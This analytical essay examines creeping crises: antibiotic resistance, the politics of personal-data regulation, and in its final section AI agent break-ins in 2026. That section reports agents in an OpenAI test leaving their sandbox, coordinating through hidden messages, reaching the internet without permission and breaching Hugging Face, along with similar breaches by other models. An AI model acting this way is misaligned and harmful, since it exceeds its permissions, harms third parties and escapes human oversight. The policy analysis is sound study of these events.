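In a large population of bacteria, a few may carry a mutation or an acquired gene that protects them from an antibiotic. The drug kills the others, and the survivors multiply with less competition. Suppose one bacterium in a million is resistant, and each course of the drug kills 99.9 per cent of the ordinary bacteria and none of the resistant ones. The first course leaves one resistant bacterium for every thousand ordinary ones, and the second leaves equal numbers of each. A rare strain can therefore become common quickly, although in real infections the immune system also kills bacteria and resistance often slows their growth.

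Every use of an antibiotic favors resistant bacteria, even when the drug doesn't help the patient. Many people still believe antibiotics work against viruses. Doctors prescribe them just in case when they have no test result, and farmers have fed them to healthy animals to make them grow faster. Resistant bacteria then spread through dirty water, poor sanitation, food, travel and hospital equipment.

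### Associated and attributable deaths

*Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* estimates deaths from resistance in 204 countries and territories, since nobody counts them directly. It starts with deaths involving sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and then estimates which kind of infection was involved, which bacterium caused it, how often that bacterium resists each drug, and how much resistance adds to the risk of dying.

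An estimated 4.71 million deaths in 2021 were associated with bacterial resistance, including 1.14 million that were attributable to it. Associated deaths are those that would not have happened if people with resistant infections had had no infection. Attributable deaths are those that would not have happened if the drugs had worked against these people's infections. The larger figure includes the smaller, although a news agency report in The Straits Times, *Drug-resistant infections putting modern medicine at risk, WHO warns* (2026), described the 4.7 million as "others", on top of the first million.

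The ratio between them shows how much difference resistance makes. If a resistant infection is *k* times as likely to kill as an equivalent treatable one, then

attributable deaths = associated deaths × (1 − 1/*k*)

The 2021 estimates give a *k* of about 1.3. Resistance therefore raised the risk of death by roughly a third on average, and about 3.6 million of these people would have died even if the drugs had worked. The attributable figure is the better measure of deaths caused by resistance.

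If current trends continue, the researchers expect 1.91 million attributable and 8.22 million associated deaths in 2050, and totals of 39.1 million attributable and 169 million associated deaths from 2025 to 2050. These forecasts are grave, but much lower than the best-known earlier one. In 2016, a review for the British government warned that resistance could kill 10 million people a year by 2050. That figure drew a great deal of attention, as well as scientific criticism.

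Attributable deaths would rise by about 70 per cent between 2022 and 2050, or a little under 2 per cent a year. Someone comparing each year with the one before would hardly see the change.

WHO's *Global antibiotic resistance surveillance report 2025* (2025) draws on more than 23 million laboratory-confirmed infections. One in six of those reported for 2023 was resistant to standard antibiotics. Between 2018 and 2023, resistance rose in more than 40 per cent of the combinations of bacterium and drug that WHO tracks, typically by 5 to 15 per cent a year. Over five years, that compounds to an increase of 28 to 100 per cent.

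The sample is far from complete because 48 per cent of countries did not report in 2023, and about half of those that did lacked the systems to produce reliable data, according to *Top 10 Public Health Challenges in 2025*. Where laboratories are scarce, doctors may test mainly patients whose first drug has failed, which would make resistance look more common than it is. A resistant infection may also still be treatable with another drug.

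### Hidden deaths, many causes and an unprofitable remedy

Alina Engström's chapter in *Understanding the Creeping Crisis* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2021) opens with the case of Karin, a Norwegian woman who had surgery in India after an accident and came home with *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that now resists most antibiotics. Doctors tried several drugs before a rarely used one saved her. If she had died, many people would have attributed her death to the accident abroad.

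Resistance has so little salience partly because it kills people who are already ill or injured, so their families and doctors tend to remember the cancer or the operation. The surgeon Ara Darzi, quoted by the Latvian news site Jauns.lv in *Cerības uz antibiotikām kļūst arvien mazākas*, says that patients now survive cancer and then die of infections that doctors could treat ten years ago. Jean-Pierre Nyemazi, who heads WHO's work on resistance, contrasted these deaths with COVID-19, "which was very visible".

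It is harder to blame anyone for antibiotic resistance than it was for CFCs. Millions of doctors, patients and farmers each contribute a little, and so do governments that neglect clean water or let pharmacies sell antibiotics freely. The biology is certain, but people can rarely trace a particular death to a particular prescription. Newspapers have not made the cause clearer. Research that Engström cites found that North American papers did not explain how resistance arises, while British papers reported a quarrel over whether doctors, patients or industry were to blame. Much coverage since 1997 has described "killer superbugs" that outwit science. In Deborah Stone's account of causal stories, such coverage presents a side effect of carelessness as an accident of nature that requires nobody to change their behavior.

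A simple campaign against antibiotics would also be wrong. A draft of the 2024 UN declaration on resistance noted that lack of access to antimicrobials and diagnostic tests causes more deaths than resistance does (UN). Poor countries therefore need more antibiotics for some patients and fewer for others, which is much harder to campaign for than an end to CFC production.

Vaccines, sanitation and infection control reduce the need for antibiotics, but patients who already have a serious bacterial infection have no general substitute for them. Until about 1960, chemists found new antibiotics faster than bacteria became resistant to the old ones. Drug companies then turned to medicines with higher profit margins, and nobody discovered a new class of antibiotics between 1987 and 2011.

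The economics discourage companies from investing in new antibiotics. A course of antibiotics is cheap and lasts days, while a patient with a chronic disease may take a medicine for life. Doctors also try to keep a new antibiotic in reserve so that it stays effective, and good policy encourages this even though it limits sales. DuPont, by contrast, could expect a treaty to force its customers to buy replacements for CFCs.

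Large companies are still leaving the field. Their antimicrobial projects fell by 35 per cent in five years, according to Jauns.lv, which relays a *Guardian* report on research by the Access to Medicine Foundation and Wellcome. GSK, with 30 projects, is one of only three large firms still investing. Some newer money comes from charities. In November 2026 the Novo Nordisk Foundation promised $60 million over four years to CARB-X (2026), a partnership that funds the early development of antibiotics, tests and vaccines. Such grants help laboratories develop drugs but don't create a market for them.

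### Outbreaks that raised the alarm locally

Antibiotic resistance has caused many precursor events. In the early 2000s resistant *Klebsiella* spread through New York City's hospitals and then across the United States. In 2006 it reached Israel and swept through the health system. The health ministry had no way to detect or stop it, so infection specialists began meeting regularly to share data and plan a response. One of them, Mitchell Schwaber, later helped write WHO's guidelines on such bacteria.

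In Pakistan, doctors reported 8,188 cases of typhoid between 2016 and 2018, of which 5,274 were extensively drug-resistant. Travellers carried the infection to Britain and the United States. Earlier, researchers had traced a gene that makes bacteria resistant to carbapenems, a class of last-resort antibiotics, from a patient in India to the surface water of Indian cities in 2010. Within three years it had appeared elsewhere, including the High Arctic.

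Each of these could have been a focusing event, and in Israel the outbreak did prompt a serious response. But an outbreak usually has a local remedy, such as isolating patients and disinfecting wards. Engström finds that leaders pay attention until an outbreak is contained and then lose interest, while the practices that breed resistance continue. The public never hears about many outbreaks. An outbreak also draws attention to one hospital's hygiene, much as the deaths at Bayway drew attention to factory safety and away from the lead in exhaust.

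No one is clearly responsible for the threat either. Authority is split between health ministries, which can regulate prescriptions, and agriculture ministries, which can regulate pig farms, and no country can keep out resistant bacteria that arrive with travellers.

### Declarations from 1998 to 2024

Much of the attention to antibiotic resistance has come from international bodies rather than the public. After WHO's 1998 resolution, the European Union set up a surveillance network and, in 2001, introduced a strategy. David Cameron, then Britain's prime minister, warned in 2014 of a return to "the dark ages of medicine". WHO's members agreed on a global action plan in 2015, and in 2016 the UN General Assembly held a high-level meeting and issued a political declaration. The UN then set up a coordination group, which called for urgent action in a 2019 report, *No Time to Wait*.

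These meetings did lead more countries to write national plans. The number with a plan rose from 79 in 2017 to 173 in 2026, according to WHO's *More countries have antimicrobial resistance plans but patients still lack testing* (2026). But Engström judged in 2021 that meaningful national responses were rare, in rich countries as well as poor ones.

Governments met again at the UN on 26 September 2024, and on 7 October they formally adopted the UN General Assembly's *Political declaration of the high-level meeting on antimicrobial resistance* (2024), this time with numerical targets. *World leaders commit to decisive action on antimicrobial resistance* (2024), a joint release by the UN agencies and WOAH, the world animal health body, gives the main target as a 10 per cent cut in deaths by 2030. Progress is easier to check on two other targets, which concern plans and laboratories.

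| Target for 2030 | Latest figure |
|---|---|
| Associated deaths 10% below the 2019 level of 4.95 million, or about 4.46 million | 4.71 million in 2021, with a rise forecast |
| 60% of countries with a funded national plan | 22% with a plan both funded and fully implemented (2026) |
| 80% of countries able to test for resistance in bacteria and fungi | 36% with a suitably equipped national laboratory (2026) |

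The fall in deaths between 2019 and 2021 is weak evidence of progress because infections other than COVID-19 became less common during the pandemic. The global burden study forecasts 13 per cent more attributable deaths in 2030 than in 2022. The figures on plans and laboratories come from governments' self-assessments, which may be too favourable.

Governments also agreed that at least 70 per cent of the antibiotics people take should come from WHO's "Access" group, common drugs that are less likely to promote resistance (World Patients Alliance's *World leaders commit to decisive action on antimicrobial resistance*). It will be hard to tell whether they meet this target, because only a little over half of countries have systems to monitor use and resistance. The declaration also asked governments to meaningfully reduce antibiotic use on farms but gave no percentage.

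The declaration called for only $100 million in catalytic funding, meant to attract larger sums, according to Africa Science News' *UNGA79*. The British government had put more than that into a single programme, the £265 million Fleming Fund, which helped countries in Africa and Asia collect data on resistance.

Britain ended the Fleming Fund in 2025, according to CIDRAP, an infectious disease news service. The decision followed a plan to cut the aid budget to 0.3 per cent of national income by 2027 to pay for defence. In a parliamentary answer, *Development Aid* (2025), the minister Stephen Doughty explained the cut and also called resistance "a top priority for the UK Government". Both statements may have been sincere, but defence took priority for funding. Wellcome, a British health charity, said the cuts would hit Africa and Asia hardest.

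The closure of the Fleming Fund also makes antibiotic resistance harder to see. The fund had helped pay for the global burden study and for laboratories in the regions where deaths are highest and data are scarcest. People know about resistance mainly through such data, so it loses what little attention it gets when governments stop paying to collect them.

Other donors have retreated too. By October 2026 the United States had dismantled its aid agency and left WHO, and France and Germany had cut their budgets, as Grossi (2026) reports in *Funding Cuts Push Global Health Partnerships Toward Local Ownership*. The American budget for 2026 reduced the State Department's main global health account by 6 per cent, to $9.4 billion, with less money for health security and other areas (KFF, *Global Health Funding in the FY 2026 National Security, Department of State*, 2026). These cuts were to global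 health in general, and nobody seems to have singled out resistance, but it had too few defenders to escape them.

### Farm antibiotics in Denmark and the Netherlands

Two of Europe's most intensive livestock producers have shown that governments can reduce antibiotic use a great deal without waiting for a catastrophe.

Denmark began to act against resistance in 1995, when researchers found bacteria in healthy pigs and chickens that resisted vancomycin, an important hospital drug. Farmers had been feeding the animals avoparcin, a related drug, to promote growth. The government banned avoparcin and started a national programme to monitor resistance in animals, food and people. By about 2000 Danish farmers had stopped using antibiotics to promote growth. Between the early 1990s and the late 2000s they roughly halved the amount of antibiotics used per kilogram of pig, while pig production grew.

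The Netherlands started later but moved faster. Dutch farms were among Europe's heaviest users of antibiotics in the 2000s. The government set targets of a 20 per cent cut from 2009 levels by 2011 and 50 per cent by 2013. Sales fell by more than half within about five years and have since fallen further.

Denmark and the Netherlands both measured antibiotic use farm by farm. Denmark has kept a national database of veterinary prescriptions since 2000. In 2010 it added a "yellow card" scheme, under which a farm whose use exceeds a threshold has to reduce it or face closer supervision and extra costs. A Dutch institute compares each farm with a benchmark for its type, and does the same for individual vets. These measurements showed how much each farmer contributed to a problem that thousands of people shared in causing. They also gave officials a yes-or-no threshold, like whether the lake froze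 in the experiments on climate graphs, except that exceeding this threshold had consequences.

Farmers also had alternatives, such as better hygiene and housing, vaccination, later weaning and different feed. These cost money and did not always work well. Danish farmers treated more sick piglets after the ban on growth promoters, and many came to rely on zinc oxide, which the EU later banned as a veterinary medicine because it pollutes the soil. Still, antibiotics that make healthy pigs grow a little faster are much easier to give up than those that treat children with sepsis.

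Denmark is a better example than the Netherlands of action on indicators alone. Dutch doctors had found people infected with resistant bacteria from pigs, and an epidemic of Q fever, a disease spread by goats, made thousands of people in the Netherlands ill between 2007 and 2010. Q fever is unrelated to antibiotic resistance, but the epidemic probably made Dutch politicians more willing to confront livestock farmers.

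These successes concern antibiotic use, and their effect on human deaths is harder to establish. Most resistant infections in hospitals are linked more to antibiotic use in medicine than in farming. The same method could still work for doctors, since many health systems already record their prescriptions.

### Whether step-by-step management is enough

Arguably, antibiotic resistance can be managed well without mobilization, and the evidence for this is better than talk of an "antibiotic apocalypse" suggests. Between 1990 and 2021, annual deaths attributable to resistance fell from 488,000 to 193,000 among children under five, and the death rate across all ages fell from 19.8 to 14.5 per 100,000. Deaths are forecast to rise by 2050, mainly because the population is growing and ageing, but the age-adjusted rate is expected to fall.

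The global burden study also breaks down the change in associated deaths between 1990 and 2019, which helps show where the improvement came from.

| Factor | Effect on associated deaths |
|---|---|
| Population growth | +1,740,000 |
| Older populations | +792,000 |
| Lower death rate from sepsis | −3,090,000 |
| Change in types of infection | −181,000 |
| Change in the bacteria responsible | +227,000 |
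| More resistance among those bacteria | +675,000 |
| Net change | +163,000 |

The gain came from fewer sepsis deaths, which owed much to vaccines, cleaner water and better care for children. Health workers provided these through ordinary programmes, many of which had other purposes. Meanwhile, resistance worsened and added 675,000 deaths. The reply is therefore right that gradual improvements in health can offset a growing threat for decades, but the gain does not mean that resistance is under control.

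The offset may also become harder to maintain. Deaths attributable to resistance have risen by almost 90 per cent among people over 70, a growing group with weaker immune systems. Deaths attributable to carbapenem resistance rose from 127,000 in 1990 to 216,000 in 2021, and doctors have few drugs left when carbapenems fail.

Better care could still do more good than new drugs. One scenario combines better treatment of severe infections with wider access to antibiotics, which would avert an estimated 92 million deaths between 2025 and 2050. New drugs against Gram-negative bacteria, a group that includes *Klebsiella*, would avert an estimated 11.1 million. The first estimate includes deaths unrelated to resistance, so the comparison is somewhat biased toward better care.

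Both scenarios require governments to spend steadily on hospitals, laboratories and drug research for 25 years, but neither requires an emergency or a dramatic change in how people live. Britain's support for the Fleming Fund, by comparison, lasted ten years.

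## Personal data: scandals, new laws and continued collection

Researchers can estimate how many people die of resistant infections, but nobody has a comparable figure for the harm from companies and governments accumulating personal data. Boin and colleagues list this accumulation as a creeping crisis, fed by weak regulation, demand for convenience and people's reliance on smart devices.

The threat is that people gradually lose control over information about their own lives. Most experience this as a series of improvements, such as a map that shows their location or a shop that keeps their size on file. They benefit at once, but the loss is spread over many years and companies and may never cause harm they can trace.

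In their chapter of the book edited by Boin and colleagues, Swapnil Vashishtha and Mark Rhinard describe how several separate inventions produced this result. Personal computers, interactive websites, smartphones and social media each made data easier to collect. Online sellers then found that they could use the data to profile their customers and target advertising at them. Companies can now predict from these profiles whether someone is pregnant or about to divorce.

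### Fines and repairs after each incident

Vashishtha and Rhinard examined eight incidents between 2013 and 2018, including data thefts from Target, Sony, Yahoo, Equifax and Marriott. In most cases, someone had warned the company or government beforehand. The news caused outrage, and politicians held hearings and blamed the company. Attention then moved elsewhere, and courts and regulators resolved the cases years later. Target, for example, had customers' card details stolen in 2013 and agreed to pay $18.5 million in 2017.

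These responses addressed the incident but not the growth in data collection. After a theft, the visible causes are a thief and a company with poor security, so the remedies are prosecution, a fine and better security. Even after all three, the company can still collect more data the next year.

The eight incidents were all scandals, so they provide little evidence about what regulators achieve when the public is not paying attention. Two of them, the Snowden disclosures and Cambridge Analytica, also became part of debates about how much data a company should be allowed to collect.

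### Snowden and the European regulation

In January 2012 the European Commission proposed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to replace a 1995 directive. Companies lobbied hard against it. By May 2013 the lead committee in the European Parliament had received more than 3,000 amendments and postponed its vote. Jan Philipp Albrecht, the Green member in charge of the bill, complained that Parliament was only watering down existing law.

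On 6 June 2013 the EU's justice commissioner, Viviane Reding, said she would not accept less protection than the old directive gave. By the next day, newspapers had published documents showing that the US National Security Agency (NSA) obtained data from Microsoft, Google, Facebook and other companies. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked the documents, and disclosures continued for months.

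Rossi (2018), in *How the Snowden Revelations Saved the EU General Data Protection Regulation*, measured the effect on salience by counting articles about internet privacy in leading newspapers of the five largest EU countries. Coverage tripled after the disclosures. He explains what followed with the political scientist Pepper Culpepper's theory of "quiet politics", in which "business power goes down as political salience goes up". Politicians tend to rely on companies for expertise unless voters are paying attention, in which case they look for other advice.

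American officials had lobbied alongside the companies in Brussels, but now the companies also had to distance themselves from their own government. Conservative members of Parliament who had resisted the bill called for a clause against NSA surveillance. The committee approved a stronger text in October 2013 with one vote against, and the full Parliament passed it in March 2014 with 621 votes in favour.

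Other researchers broadly agree. Kalyanpur and Newman (2019), in *The MNC‐Coalition Paradox*, argue that the visible presence of foreign firms such as Google and Facebook let campaigners discredit business lobbying as a whole. Laurer and Seidl (2020), in *Regulating the European data-driven economy*, argue that data protection advocates within the Commission were responsible for the original draft and that the disclosures kept it from being weakened.

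The law also needed approval from the Council, which represents national governments. Hildén (2019), in *The Politics of Datafication*, compared successive drafts with the papers that lobbyists submitted and found that the disclosures had little effect on the Council's position. Where Parliament and the Council wanted different changes, the Council usually won, and its version was closer to what business wanted.

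| Subject | Commission's draft, January 2012 | Final regulation, April 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | One law for all member states | Kept, with many national exceptions |
| Maximum fine | 2% of a company's worldwide turnover | 4% |
| Consent | Always explicit | Explicit only in certain cases, such as sensitive data |
| Demands for data from foreign authorities | No separate article | Transfers need a basis in EU law or an international agreement |

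Parliament had asked for fines of up to 5 per cent, so the disclosures probably contributed to the higher maximum. Hildén also sees the disclosures as the source of the article on foreign authorities and the stricter rules on sending data abroad. But a leaked draft from late 2011 had already contained a clause similar to that article. The Financial Times reported in June 2013 that the Commission had removed the clause after American lobbying.

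The disclosures therefore mainly rescued an existing bill. "Saved" fairly describes what happened in Parliament, but Rossi's account ends with the vote of March 2014, two years before the final text. The Council might have accepted an even weaker law if Parliament had offered one.

The GDPR was also an odd response to Snowden's revelations, because he exposed surveillance by governments and the regulation does not cover national security. In the United States, Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of domestic phone records in 2015, but in 2018 and 2024 it renewed the law behind the programme that collected data from internet companies.

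Companies also kept sending Europeans' data to the United States. In 2015 the EU's highest court struck down the agreement that allowed these transfers, citing American surveillance. The Commission negotiated a replacement, which the court struck down in 2020. In 2023 Ireland's regulator fined Meta, Facebook's parent company, €1.2 billion for its transfers. Two months later, a third agreement took effect and gave such transfers a legal basis again.

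### Cambridge Analytica and California's law

Cambridge Analytica was a British political consultancy that worked on American election campaigns. It obtained data from a personality quiz on Facebook that about 270,000 people had installed. At the time, Facebook let apps collect information about users' friends, so the data covered up to 87 million people.

In December 2015 the Guardian reported on the use of Facebook data by the consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Facebook asked the company to delete the data, and little else happened. In March 2018 a former employee, Christopher Wylie, gave the press a much fuller account, which received worldwide coverage. By then Donald Trump had won the 2016 election, and people knew his campaign had hired the consultancy. Facebook had stopped most apps from collecting data on users' friends in 2015, so the scandal was largely about a practice that had already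 ended.

The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016, before the scandal, so Vashishtha and Rhinard cannot be right that the scandal gave the negotiations new momentum. The regulation looked like a response because it took effect in May 2018, two months after the scandal broke.

California's law is a better example of what the scandal changed. In 2017 Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, had filed a proposal for a public vote on privacy. It would have let Californians find out what data companies had collected about them and forbid its sale. Facebook, Google and several telecoms companies each gave $200,000 to a campaign against it.

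After the scandal, Facebook withdrew from that campaign. Mactaggart collected more than 600,000 signatures, well over the number he needed, and offered to drop the proposal if legislators passed a similar law by 28 June 2018, the last day he could withdraw it. They passed the California Consumer Privacy Act unanimously that day. Companies disliked the act but preferred it to a law passed by voters, which would have been harder to amend.

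The act mentions Cambridge Analytica by name. The scandal weakened the opposition and probably helped to gather signatures, but Mactaggart's proposal supplied the main ideas and the deadline. He had opened a policy window himself, and the scandal made it harder for companies to close. The act left collection largely intact, and companies may gather and sell most adults' data until told to stop.

### The penalty against Facebook

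The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law in the United States, opened an investigation within days of the scandal. In July 2019 it fined Facebook $5 billion, by far its largest privacy penalty. The British regulator had fined Facebook £500,000, the maximum under the law at the time of the offence.

The FTC could impose such a large penalty because Facebook had accepted an order in 2012 not to mislead users about how it shared their information, and the agency now accused it of breaking that order. Without that order, the FTC would generally have had no power to fine the company for a first offence. The scandal gave the agency an occasion to use this existing power and created political pressure to do so.

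Facebook also had to create an independent privacy committee on its board and review the privacy risks of new products. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement. One of them, Rohit Chopra, objected that it did nothing to change the business model that rewarded Facebook for collecting data. The penalty equalled about 33 days of the company's 2018 revenue, which grew by 27 per cent in 2019. The number of people using Facebook each day also rose, from about 1.52 billion at the end of 2018 to about 1.66 billion a year later.

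### Data collection after the GDPR

The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg counted the outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms, used by more than 27,000 websites. A week after the GDPR took effect, the number used per site had fallen by 15 per cent for visitors from the EU. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17 per cent, and Google and Facebook gained relative to their competitors. By the end of 2018 the overall fall in supplier use and rise in concentration had both disappeared, although some effect persisted among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely.

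Guy Aridor, Yeon-Koo Che and Tobias Salz studied data from a company that tracks shoppers on travel websites. The GDPR reduced the number of consumers the company could observe by about 12.5 per cent. It could follow the remaining consumers for longer, and they were worth more to advertisers. One explanation is that people who used to delete their tracking files now refused consent and disappeared from the data, which made it easier to recognize everyone else.

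The GDPR did reduce how much data ordinary businesses kept. Mert Demirer and colleagues studied companies that rent computing from a large cloud provider and found that, two years after the GDPR, European companies stored 26 per cent less data than they would have if they had followed the trend of similar American companies. It is less clear whether the law changed the position of the few companies that hold the most data, since data can grow more slowly in thousands of firms while the largest platforms keep collecting.

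Consent was supposed to give people control over their data, but whether they agreed came to depend on how websites asked. In 2020, Midas Nouwens and colleagues found that only about 12 per cent of the consent banners they examined on popular British websites met minimal legal requirements. In an experiment, removing the "reject" button from the first page raised consent by more than 20 percentage points.

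Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025), in *Designing Consent*, ran a field experiment that varied the design of consent banners. When the design did not favour any option, users accepted all tracking more than half the time. When an option required extra clicks, many users chose an easier one. Others closed the banner without choosing, and a survey found considerable confusion about what closing it does. The researchers estimate that people would gain most from setting their preference once in the browser, because this would save them time on repeated decisions.

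The European Commission has since proposed to loosen the GDPR. In May 2025 it proposed exempting companies with fewer than 750 employees from most record-keeping duties. In November it published a broader package, the "digital omnibus", which would narrow the definition of personal data and make it easier for companies to train AI systems on such data. The EU's data protection authorities urged legislators in February 2026 to reject the new definition. Some parts of the package could help users, such as browser settings for consent.

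The Commission presented these changes mainly as a way to cut costs and help European companies compete. No scandal prompted them, and they came more than a decade after Snowden's disclosures. We would expect something like this from Rossi's explanation, in which companies have more influence when the public is no longer paying attention.

### Dependence on what produces the threat

People can know about data collection, dislike it, and still want the services it supports. Vashishtha and Rhinard consider dependence on data a main reason for the weak response. Police work, food supply and energy distribution all rely on large amounts of data, so officials cannot restrict its use without disrupting something people need. Companies that profit from the data also lobby against restrictions, and people disagree about whether the problem concerns money, security or morality.

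A more private social network can match an existing one's technology and still be a poor substitute, because people who switch leave their friends behind unless they all move together. CFCs were easier to replace because a refrigerator's usefulness didn't depend on which refrigerators other people bought.

In *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture*, Athey, Catalini and colleagues (2026) used a field experiment that began in 2014 to study how much privacy people will give up for convenience. A project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where many students understand computers, offered bitcoin to all 4,494 undergraduates. Those who took part had to choose a digital wallet to hold it, and the wallets differed in how much they revealed to companies, the government and the public. The researchers had also asked the students how much they cared about privacy.

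The researchers randomly varied small details of the process. The order of the wallets affected which one students adopted, even when their choice conflicted with their stated preferences. Giving students more information about the privacy trade-offs did not make their choices more consistent. Some students also read reassuring but irrelevant information about encryption, and became less likely to protect themselves from surveillance.

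In another part of the experiment, the researchers asked students for their friends' email addresses and offered some of the students a free pizza in return. The offer sharply reduced the share of students who protected their friends' privacy. Susan Athey told Stanford News (2017) that people generally do not seem willing to take "expensive actions or even very small actions" to preserve their privacy.

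An email address is not very sensitive, and students may reasonably have thought that their friends wouldn't mind. The pizza result is therefore weak evidence about how people treat medical records or private messages. The effect of the wallets' order is harder to dismiss, because students who cared about privacy could have chosen a different wallet with almost no effort.

### Whether continued use shows informed acceptance

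One reply is that people knowingly let companies learn about them in exchange for free maps, messages and entertainment. People can complain about privacy in a survey without giving anything up, so what they do may be a better guide to what they want. On this view, the collection of personal data isn't a crisis, and governments that restrict it would be overriding people's choices.

Many people evidently do not mind being tracked on an ordinary website, or mind it less than another click. In the cookie experiment, users accepted everything in more than half of their choices when refusing was just as easy. Farronato and colleagues estimate that, if each website has to ask separately, users are best off when dismissing a clear banner counts as acceptance.

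But people's answers change with how the question is asked. When researchers asked consumers how much they would want for their Facebook data, they wanted 22 per cent less if sharing was the default than if not sharing was, and 37 per cent less if the suggested prices were $0 to $50 instead of $50 to $100. In 2021 Apple began to require iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, and by most estimates the majority refused. Meta expected the change to cost it about $10 billion in revenue in 2022. A simple prompt would not have made such a difference if people had firmly accepted tracking.

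People also have little chance of knowing what they are accepting. In *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, Cofone (2026) uses an online field experiment to argue that people who say they value privacy still disclose data because they are uncertain about the risk. Someone who gives a shop their address cannot know who will hold it in ten years or what they will combine it with. This could also explain why extra information did not help the students much, since they could not learn from a description of a wallet what would eventually happen to their data.

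Other people's decisions matter too. More than 99 per cent of those whose data the Facebook quiz may have exposed had never installed it, so their continued use of Facebook could not show that they had agreed to share data with the quiz. In a 2023 study by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, American college students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for a month while others kept using it, but would have paid an average of $28 for everyone at their university, including themselves, to give it up. This shows that people may use a service and still wish it did not exist, although the study concerns the app as a whole, not its collection of data.

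People's continued use of these services is good evidence that they would rather accept data collection than go without them, but it does little to show that they would choose the same amount of collection if they could keep the services, understood the risks and could decide together.

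## The AI agent break-ins of 2026 and the response to them

The scandals over personal data exposed things that companies and governments had chosen to do, but no person had planned the break-in that became public in July 2026. AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, got out of a test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. By early December, this break-in and several others had led to hearings, bills, pauses and a signed accord, but Congress had not passed a law limiting what AI developers may do.

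### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, so it ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on these tasks rarely gave up, and some began looking for solutions on other companies' systems. From 11 to 13 July they took control of parts of Hugging Face's systems and obtained a limited amount of private data.

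OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but they left messages for one another and divided up the work. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents took part in these exchanges between 7 and 13 July. AFP reported that nearly 700 joined the attack itself.

Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew at first what was happening. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity on its own systems on 19 July. Its staff connected that activity to the break-in on 20 July, and the company told the public on 21 July.

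Signs had been appearing inside OpenAI for two months. An agent first left a message for others on 12 May, and later that month a team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage. Security staff repaired the damage and let the tests resume, but those in charge of the repair did not know how significant the messages were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. This resembles a creeping crisis on a small scale, with precursor events and a competent repair that dealt only with a symptom.

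On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. So the July break-in was the first to get wide attention, but not the first of its kind. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that by October, agents from major technology companies had breached the websites of private companies, research institutions and several government agencies.

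### The break-in against Birkland's criteria

The July break-in meets most of Birkland's criteria for a potential focusing event.

| Criterion | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | Outsiders had no warning, though OpenAI had seen signs since May | Met |
| Relatively rare | The public knew of nothing similar on this scale | Met in July, less clearly by autumn |
| Harmful, or reveals possible future harm | Little direct damage, but agents had attacked another company without instructions | Met through the second half of the criterion |
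| Concentrated on an area or community | One company and the developers who rely on it | Partly met |
| Public and policymakers learn together | OpenAI went public a day after it made the connection | Met |

The break-in fits the definition of a focusing event better than COVID-19 did, and Three Mile Island is the closest earlier case. Both showed that a complex system could escape its operators' control, and neither caused damage that could be shown in a photograph. People therefore had to judge the break-in largely by what it suggested about the future, which left plenty of room for disagreement.

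OpenAI's own description of the incident also changed. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced a partnership with Hugging Face to deal with a "security incident during model evaluation". Five weeks later it called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. In writing on AI risk, a warning shot is an incident serious enough to show a danger but not so serious that it prevents a response. Companies usually try to limit the wider significance people see in an accident, as the oil industry did after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, but OpenAI chose to emphasize it.

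### The response up to December 2026

The table separates attention, voluntary measures and binding law. Bills, hearings and inquiries count as attention until they produce a rule or a penalty.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| By April | New York completes its RAISE Act on advanced AI, in force from January 2027 | Binding law, before the break-in |
| June | A bill on the most advanced models enters the House | Attention, before the break-in |
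| 6 July | Illinois's law on AI audits is signed | Binding law, before the break-in |
| 23 July | House members propose a "kill switch" bill | Attention |
| July to September | OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training and tests | Voluntary |
| 12 September | Anthropic's chief executive calls for the industry to "pace the frontier" | Voluntary |
| 25 September | The US announces a channel with China for AI incidents | Voluntary |
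| September | OpenAI cancels the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Voluntary |
| 29 September | Six chief executives and President Trump sign an accord | Voluntary |
| 30 September | The Senate holds a hearing on rogue agents, and an FTC official confirms an inquiry | Attention |
| November | House members form an AI safety caucus | Attention |

The first bill after OpenAI's disclosure came two days later. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that it would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. But *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that Representative Jay Obernolte had already introduced a bill on frontier models, the most advanced ones, in June. The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers had also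 reportedly started before OpenAI's disclosure, so the break-in cannot have caused it.

Companies moved faster than Congress. OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible for the attack, delayed its largest training runs and tightened security. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside cyber tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks. These pauses were short. OpenAI restarted its largest planned run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

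In late September, OpenAI paused most other work with its most capable models after an agent in training again got past internet controls. It also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. No law required the cancellation, and cancelling a finished product is much more expensive than delaying a training run.

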